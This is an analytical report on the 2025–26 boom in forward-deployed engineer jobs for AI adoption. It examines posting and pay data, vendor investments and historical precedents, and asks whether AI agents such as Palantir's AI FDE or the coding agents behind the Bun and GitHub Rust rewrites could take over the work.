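Postings for FDE jobs on the job site Indeed rose 729%, from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to Business Insider figures cited in Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). The investor Tunguz mistakenly calls this an 828% increase, apparently because the new count is about 8.3 times the old one and he didn't subtract the original 100%.

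The labour-data firm Lightcast found that postings for forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) from January to August 2026 were up by more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, while postings for all tech jobs grew 13%. Lightcast puts the increase in FDE postings since 2023 at more than 4,600% (Fore, 2026, *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*). Tunguz cites LinkedIn data in which FDE postings grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, compared with 13-fold for other AI engineering jobs.

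Both firms' figures show growth, but by different amounts. Lightcast's two percentages put 2026 postings at about 47 times the 2023 level and about 11 times the 2025 level, so its postings grew only about fourfold between 2023 and 2025. LinkedIn's grew ten times as much. Lightcast's 2025 figure leaves out the last four months of that year, when postings may have been much higher, but this probably can't explain the whole gap, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

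AI companies have shifted their own hiring in the same direction. For the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson reviewed the companies' careers pages in early March (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026). Over a year, the share of vacancies for technical staff who help customers adopt AI had risen from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson also report that OpenAI's 21 chip-design vacancies were 3% of its total, so it must have had about 700 vacancies, roughly 120 of them for adoption work.

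Listings for forward-deployed engineers have grown quickly but are still rare. LinkUp counted about 300 active US listings in 2022 and 2023 and more than 5,000 by early 2026, or about one in every 1,500 of the seven to eight million listings for all jobs. Customer service representatives still had at least 100,000 listings after a fall of about 30%. LinkUp counts any listing whose description contains the phrase "forward-deployed engineer", so the total could include sales jobs that involve working with these engineers.

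Some of the growth is also old jobs with a new name. When Deloitte announced an FDE practice in December 2025, Forrester's analyst saw "a consulting rebrand with better vocabulary". TBR's *Forward-deployed Engineers* describes software and cloud companies as giving the title to consulting staff they already had. The largest case may be Microsoft's Frontier Company, with 6,000 engineers and salespeople. Sources told Directions on Microsoft (2026) that it looked like a makeover of existing consulting groups. If so, the reorganisation involved more people than there were FDE vacancies on Indeed.

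A few large employers could also account for much of the boom. Tunguz reports that Google and Deloitte placed 40% of visible postings. If that share holds for Indeed's count, the two companies placed more than 2,100 of the 5,330 adverts, and a hiring freeze at both would make the whole occupation appear to be shrinking.

Duplicate adverts distort the total more than the growth rate. If employers post every job in three cities, the count is three times too high in both years and the growth rate is still right. The growth rate is wrong only if employers have started to duplicate more, as they may when competing for the same few candidates. The count can also be too low. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing can lead to ten hires, though it can also lead to none.

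India is the clearest case of a boom that may be cooling. Indeed's postings there were nearly 19 times the previous year's level in June 2026, almost 16 times in July and just over six times in August. Agnihotri (2026), in *AI Hiring Boom Pushes FDE Jobs Higher, but Questions Remain*, cautions that vacancy counts can't show how many people employers hired or whether the jobs were new. The falling multiple is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect employers posting fewer jobs or having already begun to post more in the same months a year earlier.

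Still, the boom is probably more than a change of job titles. OpenAI planned to have about 50 FDEs in 2025, according to eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand*. By July 2026 its deployment business had hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), although many came from companies OpenAI bought.

Demand for people who know AI extends well beyond this one job title. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) found AI-related terms in 5.4% of all US job postings at the end of April. Software development postings that month were up 14% from a year earlier, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). But a programmer who uses AI to write code isn't doing adoption work, so these figures are better evidence that AI skills are becoming normal than that adoption skills are scarce.

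### What the pay shows

In Lightcast's data, the median advertised salary for FDEs is more than $188,000, about 30% above the median of about $145,000 for traditional software engineers. In Singapore, the recruitment agency Randstad puts mid-career FDE pay at S$120,000 a year or more, compared with S$90,000 or more for software engineers.

Part of this 30% premium pays for things other than skill at adoption. LinkUp describes FDE jobs as requiring senior engineering skill, while the median for software engineers includes people early in their careers. FDEs also travel more. If greater experience alone raised pay by 20%, a premium of about 8% (1.30 / 1.20 ≈ 1.08) would remain for everything else, including the travel. A fair estimate would compare engineers with the same experience at similar companies, but median salaries from adverts don't allow that comparison.

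Pay for the same title also varies widely. In June, Lee found the software company Databricks offering at least S$20,700 a month for an FDE in Singapore, while Singtel offered at least S$5,000. In the United States, some of Anthropic's forward-deployed roles pay up to $400,000, and Tunguz puts senior FDE pay at the AI labs at $350,000 to $550,000, compared with a median of $215,000 at Palantir. Much of this gap probably reflects what AI labs pay engineers of any kind.

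The median pay for FDEs in a single year shows that employers will pay well for people who can do both halves of the job. It is well above what the typical bank teller or school crossing guard earns. To find out whether FDEs are becoming scarcer, we'd need more than one year of data, to see whether their pay is rising faster than other engineers' pay.

### Who is paying for it

AI companies have started to pay for adoption work themselves. On 4 May 2026, Anthropic announced a new company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that don't have the engineers to do the work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a network of doctors' practices, where engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools that reduce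 the time spent on notes, billing codes and insurers' approvals. Forrester values the venture at $1.5 billion and reports that it formally launched on 15 July as Ode with Anthropic.

OpenAI followed on 11 May with the OpenAI Deployment Company, in which it holds a majority stake alongside 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that connect other firms' software). The company started with more than $4 billion and an agreement to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. AWS announced its $1 billion FDE organisation on 30 June, and two days later Microsoft committed $2.5 billion to its Frontier Company. Tunguz puts the total at $9.75 billion, including a $750 million fund for Google Cloud's partners.

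Much of this money won't create new adoption jobs. AWS's $1 billion also covers customer credits, marketing funds and payments to partners, according to Constellation Research, and Quartz reports that AWS will fill some of the roles by moving its own staff. Directions on Microsoft couldn't determine whether Microsoft's $2.5 billion is new money. OpenAI is using part of its $4 billion to buy firms whose engineers were already doing this work.

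Even if all the money were new, it might not show that adoption work pays for itself. Suppose a team of FDEs costs $1 million and the customer pays $700,000 for it. The vendor loses $300,000 on the team, but still comes out ahead if the customer then spends $2 million a year on the vendor's AI and half of that is profit. Tunguz thinks this is part of the plan, because a customer whose routines run on one company's AI would have to rebuild them to switch. He also reports that OpenAI's investors have a minimum return of 17.5%, which makes the size of their investment weaker evidence of their confidence in the business.

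Demand for vendors' FDEs therefore depends partly on competition between AI companies. If that competition eased, or if AI became so cheap that extra usage earned little profit, vendors might stop subsidising the engineers. Customers who still needed the work would then have to pay full price or do it themselves.

### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

People who argue that adoption is the bottleneck often cite a finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots make no measurable difference to profit. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported it in *The GenAI Divide*, a preliminary report from MIT's Project NANDA. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

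The 95% figure seems to come from counting companies that never ran a pilot. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* reports that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in full operation. The 95% without a system in full operation therefore includes the 80% that never piloted one. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. Wiblin makes the same criticism, and adds that the researchers set an extremely high bar for success, which the successful companies cleared within six months.

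So a better summary would be that three-quarters of pilots hadn't succeeded yet, though even that is uncertain. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Futuriom complains that the report contains no data to support the 95%. BigDATAwire objects that the report counted a pilot as a failure if it didn't produce lasting profit gains, even if it helped in other ways. The sample is also small, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three.

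The report's more relevant result for adoption work is that projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for projects that companies built alone. This is weaker evidence for hiring FDEs than it seems. The success rate for pilots was 25%, and no mix of the two groups could average below 33%, so the figures must come from different samples or use different definitions of success. Companies that can afford outside help may also choose better projects.

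Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the 95% with a Wharton business school report from two months later, in which 75% of companies already saw a positive return on generative AI. Both reports could be accurate, because a manager may be right that AI saves her staff time even if she can't find the saving in the company's profits. Both are also old by AI standards. When the MIT research ended, the best models could do software tasks of about an hour.

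One pattern in the MIT report does support the idea of an adoption bottleneck. More than 80% of the organisations had piloted general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and about 40% had deployed them, while 5% had deployed systems built for business use. Employees can use a chatbot as soon as they log in, but the other systems need most of the steps in the insurer's project, and companies were getting stuck on those steps in 2025.

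### Are there only 2,000 people who can do it?

The strongest claim about scarcity is that only about 2,000 engineers in the United States can reliably turn company AI projects into measurable returns. It comes from *Study*, a press release by Christian & Timbers, a firm that companies hire to find executives and engineers. Its researchers spent six months mapping more than 17,000 US forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) through LinkedIn, professional networks and direct contact, and interviewed more than 300 engineers and more than 250 executives. They classed about 2,000 of the FDEs as "elite" because they had repeatedly put AI into operation with documented results.

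This standard relies on past results, but most people in the occupation are new. OpenAI created its FDE team only in 2024, and most of the growth in vacancies has come since early 2025. An excellent engineer who started last year may not have had time to finish several projects and document the profits. She might also have spent six months with a customer whose managers never approved access to the data, and classing her as not elite would blame her for the customer's failure.

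The number is also imprecise. Christian & Timbers reached it by two methods, one of which included analysing about 300 engineers. If these had been a random sample and 12% had qualified, the margin of error would put the total between about 1,400 and 2,600 people. The sample probably wasn't random, because researchers who work through professional networks tend to find people who know one another. Nearly 80% of the elite group trace their careers to Palantir. That may mean Palantir trains people unusually well, or that the researchers found it easier to recognise experience gained there.

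Christian & Timbers also makes money from companies that believe such people are hard to find. In *The AI-Native Builder Report 2026* (2026), the firm uses its own searches to put total yearly pay for FDEs from Palantir and the leading AI labs at $620,000, and warns that offers below $500,000 won't attract them. These figures could still be accurate, but clients who ask a recruiter for the most sought-after candidates will push up the average.

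The total of 17,000 is more useful than the 2,000. If it is about right, and if Indeed's 5,330 postings were for US jobs, there was nearly one vacancy for every three people doing the work. That suggests a shortage in the spring of 2026, even allowing generously for duplicates and relabelled jobs. New occupations often go through this at first, because many employers are trying to build teams at once.

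The supply is already growing. Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026) reports that JC Christian, a co-founder of the search firm, advises companies to hire junior FDEs and have them work under experienced ones. His advice makes sense only if people can learn the job. According to Orosz, Palantir has hired people with as little as a year of work experience after university. OpenAI plans to hire or train 200 FDEs in Singapore over the next few years. According to Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, AWS is helping its consulting partners build their own FDE teams, which will use AWS's ready-made tools.

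Customers are also trying to do without the vendors' engineers. In Christian & Timbers' survey of 140 personnel and technology chiefs, 70% of large companies were building or planning their own FDE teams. Forrester calls the vendors' engineers "training wheels" and expects permanent teams on the customer's payroll to take over the work. This would move the jobs without necessarily reducing their number. An engineer who spends two years inside one insurer would know its claims system better than a vendor's visiting engineer, though much of that knowledge would be worth less to another employer.

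The consulting firms could add more people than anyone else. Forrester reports that Cognizant has set up a unit for Europe, the Middle East and Africa with a target of 5,000 certified engineers, equal to nearly 30% of the number of FDEs that Christian & Timbers found in the United States. That many engineers may bring down the price of the technical half of the work, though a certificate doesn't prove that an engineer can persuade a sceptical claims department.

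## How long did adoption jobs last in earlier waves of technology?

In the early 2000s, employers would often "scramble to find workers capable of implementing 'hot' new technologies", according to *Computer Systems Analysts, Database Administrators, and Computer Scientists*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook for 2004–05. In earlier waves of technology, some adoption jobs lasted for decades and others faded within two or three years. Much depended on how many other things a firm had to change when it adopted the technology, and on how soon it had to change them again.

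### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A typical American factory in the early 1880s had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, even if that didn't suit the sequence of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

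*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors changed factories over about forty years. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft (group drive). Later, they put a motor on every machine (unit drive) and removed the shafts, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.

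The saving on energy was never the main benefit. Fuel was between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, so burning a quarter less coal cut total costs by less than 1%. But in 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. (Manufacturers whose conversions had gone badly were probably less keen to report.)

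Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to factory owners having little reason to replace sound buildings and working steam engines. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. The rate was above 5% between 1919 and 1929, when many firms built new single-storey plants around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

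Expensive power and low wages held electricity back, as well as the need to reorganise. Utility power became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914. The end of mass immigration also pushed industrial wages 50–70% higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier, which gave firms a better reason to save labour. Forty years is therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to reorganise around a new technology.

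### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turns this pattern into a general model. Electricity and computing are general purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy can use them. To benefit, a firm also has to make investments, such as in new routines and training, that national statistics mostly miss.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its routines, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics include the ten people's hours but not the routines they are creating. When the ten return to production, output rises to 120. Measured productivity then rises by a third, which overstates the improvement, because some of the gain is a return on twenty person-years of work that nobody recorded as an investment.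 On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted US productivity figures for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software. Their adjusted figure for the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one. This is a model's estimate of something nobody measures directly, but it suggests that firms put a lot of unrecorded work into fitting computers into their business.

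The ten people in the example are adoption workers. The firm needs them during the dip, when the results look worst, and can let them go just as the gains arrive. So companies can hire more adoption workers even when few companies can point to profits from AI. But the dip is poor evidence that gains will follow, since a technology that never paid off would look the same in its first few years.

### A model of installation and upkeep

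How far demand falls after the boom depends on what firms do once the system is running. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. A thousand firms adopt a technology along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer firms are left. If p is the share of firms that have adopted, the number adopting per year is:

0.8 × 1,000 × p × (1 − p)

At a growth rate of 0.8, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of firms in about five and a half years. Each installation takes 10 person-months of work, and upkeep then takes 1 person-month per firm per year.

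At the midpoint, 200 firms adopt the technology each year, which takes 2,000 person-months of work. The 500 firms that already have it need another 500 person-months a year for upkeep, so total demand is 2,500. Once every firm has adopted, only upkeep is left, and demand falls to 1,000 person-months a year.

The last column of the table assumes that firms rebuild their systems every two years, so half the firms using the technology rebuild each year. It also assumes that a rebuild takes as much work as the original installation.

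| Years from midpoint | Firms using it | Installation work | Installation and upkeep | With a rebuild every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 39 | 301 | 340 | 536 |
| −2 | 168 | 1,118 | 1,286 | 2,126 |
| 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 832 | 1,118 | 1,950 | 6,110 |
| 4 | 961 | 301 | 1,262 | 6,066 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

(Work is in person-months a year.)

If firms install once, an adoption worker who enters the field at the midpoint sees demand halve within four years. If firms rebuild every two years, demand rises to more than double the install-once midpoint level and stays there. Long-run demand is 1,000 plus 10,000 divided by the years between rebuilds, so rebuilding about every seven years would be enough to keep it near 2,500.

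Faster adoption squeezes the same installation work into fewer years, which makes for a bigger boom and a sharper fall. Fitting the same kind of curve to Devine's figures for 1899 and 1929 gives a rate of about 0.14 for the spread of electric power through factories, rather than 0.8. At that rate, only 35 of the thousand firms adopt in the midpoint year. Installation then needs 350 person-months, less than the 500 for upkeep, and total demand climbs towards 1,000 with hardly any boom or bust. This is only a rough comparison, because Devine's figures are shares of horsepower, not of firms. Someone who started wiring factories at 25 in 1899 would have been 55 in 1929, with about a fifth of the capacity still to convert.

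Factories also rebuilt rarely. They did so twice in about forty years, first to switch from the old shafts to group drive and then to unit drive. At one rebuild every twenty years, long-run demand in the model is 1,500.

### Webmasters

When companies first went online in the 1990s, one person often designed, built and ran the whole website, according to The History of the Web's *What Happened to the Webmaster*. The Princeton Review's *A Day in the Life of a Webmaster* cites a 1996 magazine survey in which 35% of respondents had the title "webmaster", which none had held a year earlier. An early newspaper article, *Web Masters Spinning New Image*, reports that most webmasters earned between $45,000 and $65,000, and that IBM and Microsoft were already avoiding the title, which Microsoft found too imprecise.

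Employers then split the job up. According to CertMag's *Job profile*, engineers took over the servers and networks, interface developers the pictures, and web developers the code behind the site. Meiert (2026) recalls in *Maybe the “Webmaster” Isn’t Dead After All* that Google still had a Webmaster Team, with its own career ladder, when he joined it in 2008. By the 2010s, "webmaster" felt dead to him as a title. The title had been in wide use for about fifteen years.

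The work webmasters did outlasted their job title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers* counts 220,100 such jobs in the United States in 2025, with median pay of $99,520, nearly twice the median for all workers. It lists webmasters as one speciality among several.

It is harder to tell whether the number of jobs is still growing, because the bureau has widened the category since 2016 to include digital designers. *Job Outlook for: Web Developers*, a careers page that copies the bureau's figures, lists 162,900 web developers in 2016. The 2025 total for the wider category is 35% higher. The 2025 figure for web developers alone is 87,400, which is 46% lower. The like-for-like change would be between those two percentages.

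Pay is easier to compare. Median pay for web developers was $64,970 in May 2015, according to the bureau's text as reprinted in Working World, and $92,650 ten years later. Pay rose 43%, but US consumer prices rose about 35%, so web developers gained only about 5% in real terms. The bureau's ten-year forecasts of job growth have fallen from 27% for 2014–24 to 13% for 2016–26 and 5% for 2025–35. Building websites has been a good living for thirty years, but the skill doesn't seem to have become much scarcer over the last ten.

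Frequent rebuilding probably explains a lot of this. A company that put up a few pages of text in 1996 wanted an online shop a few years later, and then a site that worked on phones.

### Business software and IT services

The closest precedent for a forward-deployed engineer's project is the installation of company-wide business software, such as a single system for accounts, orders and stock. According to the 2004–05 handbook, a company might need several systems analysts to get a new system running but not all of them afterwards, so it hired them on contracts of several months to two years or more. Experienced consultants often trained the company's own staff during the project. AWS now promises its AI customers much the same training.

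Each of these projects was temporary, but the occupation survived. The United States had 468,000 systems analysts in 2002, with median pay of $62,890. By 2025 the median was $105,850, about twice what the typical US worker earned. But prices rose by nearly 80% over that period and analysts' pay by 68%, so their real pay fell slightly. Changes in job categories may explain some of the fall. In 2002 some analysts specialised in testing software, and the bureau now groups software testers with software developers, who earn more. Even so, these figures show little sign that skill at installing business systems became scarcer over two decades in which companies bought many of them.

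The IT services industry employed many of these analysts and sent them from one customer to the next. When one kind of project became routine, customers usually needed another technology installed. The handbook mentions online commerce, wireless networks and security. The industry could therefore keep growing even if no customer ever rebuilt anything. The handbook projected slower job growth than in the 1990s, partly because firms were sending routine work overseas. An American analyst could lose her job to offshoring even while world demand for systems analysis was rising.

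In-house work doesn't have to pay less than work for a vendor, though installers sometimes worry about pay when their work moves to the customer's own staff. In 2002, analysts at IT services firms earned $67,690, about 14% more than analysts at insurers. In 2025, however, median pay for web and digital interface designers was $133,260 in finance and insurance and $109,990 at IT services firms. These are different occupations, so the figures don't show that the gap has reversed.

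### The prompt engineers of 2023

Prompt engineering means wording instructions so that an AI model gives better results. In 2023 it looked like a new profession. Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, according to Time for Kids' *This AI Job Is Hot*, and one instructor's online courses had already attracted about 2,000 students. Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, recalls the promise of $200,000 salaries with no coding required.

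Searches for prompt engineering jobs on Indeed peaked in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Searches measure job seekers' interest rather than vacancies, but vacancies were also rare. Vu and Oppenlaender's *Prompt Engineer* (2025) collected LinkedIn adverts from 60 countries on a single day in April 2025. Of 20,662 adverts for five data and AI jobs, 72 were for prompt engineers, or about one in 290. The researchers expect the number has fallen since, because AI agents increasingly write and refine their own prompts.

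They looked only for adverts with the exact title, so they would have missed people doing the same work under another name. They also left out "AI engineer", partly because its duties had come to overlap with prompt engineering. That title came first on LinkedIn's 2026 list of rising jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*. Some of the prompt engineering work of 2023 has probably moved into AI engineer jobs, but mostly into ones that also require programming, so someone who had learned only to write prompts couldn't easily get them.

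As companies needed more work on their websites, they paid specialists to do it. People also write far more prompts than they did in 2023, but hardly anyone earns a living from that alone. Malcolm Frank, a software executive quoted by TechSpot, said prompt engineering had turned "from a job into a task". It was easy to learn, so office workers picked it up, and the models got better at understanding badly written requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted in 2022 that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years.

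### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't rearrange a factory, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. Writing prompts was an early example. In the model, if AI cut each rebuild from ten person-months to three, long-run demand would be 2,500 instead of 6,000, even with a rebuild every two years.

On the other hand, AI changes much faster than electric motors did. This helps adoption workers only if the changes force customers to rebuild, and many may not. When a power station installed a better generator, the factories it supplied didn't have to move their machines. Similarly, an insurer whose AI proposes payments on small claims may be able to swap in a better model and rerun its old tests, which is closer to upkeep. If the new model were good enough to settle claims without a handler, the insurer would have to agree on new permissions, test for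 rarer mistakes and decide who hears appeals, which is closer to a rebuild.

Firms also don't rebuild just because something better exists. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its old line shafts with an electric motor in 1962, long after unit drive had become standard. An insurer that took six months to get its lawyers and claims handlers to accept one system may be just as reluctant to start again. Rapid progress could also make firms delay adoption work, because a system they install this year may look poor next year.

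Competition could instead push companies to rebuild, if a rival that has done so can settle claims in an hour instead of a week. There is little evidence yet, because many companies installed their first AI agents only in the past year or two and haven't had to decide whether to replace them.

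## Can AI do the adoption work itself?

Palantir now offers a software version of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE). It is called AI FDE, and it is an agent that takes instructions in plain English and works inside Foundry, the platform where Palantir's customers keep and use their data. If agents like this can do most of what an FDE does, the shortage of FDEs could end without anyone training more.

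### What Palantir's AI FDE does

Suppose the insurer that wants help with water-damage claims already uses Foundry. An analyst there asks AI FDE to match every plumber's invoice to its claim and flag any that exceed the policy limit. According to Palantir's *AI FDE*, a page of the company's documentation, the agent then takes four steps:

1. It analyses the request, along with any files the analyst has given it.
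2. It works out which Foundry operations would do the job.
3. It carries them out, and uses the result of each action to choose the next.
4. It returns an explanation and documentation.

During the third step it can check some of its own work, for instance by previewing how code would change the data. It can also connect Foundry to other systems, audit who has access to what, and build applications for staff. That covers most of the technical half of a deployment, at least for a customer whose data is in Foundry.

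People still have to do the rest. An administrator has to switch the agent on. It comes with information about how Foundry works but none about the customer's data, so the analyst has to supply the relevant files. It has only her permissions, so it can't open the payments database unless she can. By default, it makes changes on a branch, a separate copy that doesn't affect the live system, and proposes them for review.

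Someone also has to know what counts as a correct result. If one claims handler knows that a certain builder's invoices need extra checking and has never told anyone, AI FDE could match every invoice, pass its own checks and still miss the suspicious ones. Palantir's documentation lists what the agent can do but gives no success rates, so it's weak evidence of how many engineers the agent could replace.

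### Half a million lines in 11 days

Better evidence comes from companies that used AI in 2026 to rewrite their own software. Bun is a tool that programmers use to run JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running Anthropic's Claude ported all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May.

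Before Claude began rewriting Bun, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were interfering with one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others did nothing but look for reasons the code was wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and adjusted the process when something went wrong. The programmer Simon Willison called the project "extremely sophisticated" on the day Sumner published his account (Willison 2026).

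The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work, while he spent 11. He and his colleagues kept working on the new code afterwards, but even if this took another 110 days, they would have saved more than 80% of the working days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to choose a project that suited Anthropic's model.

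GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, took longer over a similar job. It moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two (quoted in Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026). With agents, it took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes merged after review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Toub estimated that the work took roughly three weeks of his own time and cost about $120,000 in AI use (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

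Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that lets other programs use the new software, so GitHub's publicity, which credited "just one engineer", is true only in a narrow sense. Toub's three weeks don't include the teammates' time. But no human read all 800,000 lines, so the reviewers can't have spent anything like a team-year on it.

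These projects have made some doubts about AI and old software outdated. Microsoft once advertised a job with the target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen replied that it is dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun's agents worked at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month, and GitHub's at about 240,000. But van Deursen was worried about boards in government and finance, whose systems are usually much harder to replace than Bun.

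Bun and GitHub's agent software were good candidates for porting because the new version was correct if it did the same thing as the old one. Bun's tests made more than a million separate checks on each type of computer, but 19 known faults still got through, mostly where code that looks the same in both languages does different things. Sumner also knew the code well because he had written the first version of Bun himself. Users hardly notice a port that goes well, so nobody had to persuade them to work differently.

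When an insurer with a database from the 1990s wants its claims handlers to work differently, the database may have few tests and its original author may be gone. Osmani (2026) writes in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that the code in old systems no longer fully describes how they work, because some of the rules are in people's heads or in what other teams have come to expect. Engineer's Codex is optimistic about rewrites, but it also warns that agents miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

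When agents write code this fast, people can become the slow part. Uber's agents have removed more than a million lines of unused code, but the changes still go to the teams that own the code for review, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), the two engineers who presented Spotify's coding agent, say in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* that the company has had to deal with a bottleneck of automated pull requests. Even Anthropic, which sells coding agents, tells customers in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that "change management still sets the pace."

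### Standard connections and AI colleagues

If standard products make the integration work unnecessary, AI doesn't have to do it. Suppose companies use 50 kinds of business software and 10 AI products. Linking each AI product to each kind of software separately takes 500 connections. If they all follow a common standard, each needs only one connection, for a total of 60. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and the Copilot software that GitHub rewrote supports it.

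Vendors can also build tools that do parts of the job that used to need an expert. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that analyses an old program and turns its behaviour into rules that a computer can test. After a person approves the plan, the add-on rewrites the program, runs both versions on the same inputs and reports whether the results match. Turner thinks its analysis could help with scientific software whose developer has left the university, a common way for knowledge about a program to be lost.

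Companies that buy a standard product can still need help making it work with their data. Salesforce's *Today's Hottest Role*, an article promoting FDEs, describes a booking company that built its first AI agent with Salesforce's ready-made tools. The agent sometimes couldn't answer customers' questions because its data library had a fault and updates to the help articles weren't reaching the system it relied on. The company needed help to fix this, but AI agents are getting good at technical problems like tracing a broken data link.

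A more ambitious possibility is an AI worker that joins a company the way a remote employee does. The insurer would give it an email account, a manager and access to the screens that handlers already use. It would read old claims, ask colleagues when it got stuck and learn from corrections. Nobody would have to build special connections or redesign the claims routine before it started. Most of the steps in a deployment exist because today's AI can't start work this way.

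### Is slow adoption a sign of missing ability?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is the main reason companies have been slow to use AI outside programming. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the common explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". Companies hire people all the time, even though it's hard to tell who will be good and a bad hire is expensive. An AI with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes, pick up what other copies of itself had already learned, and come with a known record. Patel argues that if such an AI existed, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

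Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a type of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Another lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task will be something else. Training a separate model for each lab and task would never be worthwhile, whereas a person can learn them from a few corrections.

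On this view, forward-deployed engineers write down the company's rules, choose the examples and build the tests because AI can't yet pick these things up by working there. If AI learns to do that, most of this work will disappear. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

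The comparison with hiring leaves some things out. A new employee usually fills an existing job, under rules the company has used for years. She starts with small decisions, and if she misreads a policy, the mistake affects only her own claims. If the insurer runs 500 copies of one AI, the same mistake can affect every claim it handles, which is a reason to test the AI more than any new employee. The insurer can have the AI work through 3,000 old claims before it starts, but somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

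In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take the opposite view and argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both men reviewed in draft, describes four stages in that process. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones. A chess program could surpass every human after hours of practice against itself, but self-driving cars needed two decades of trials on real roads.

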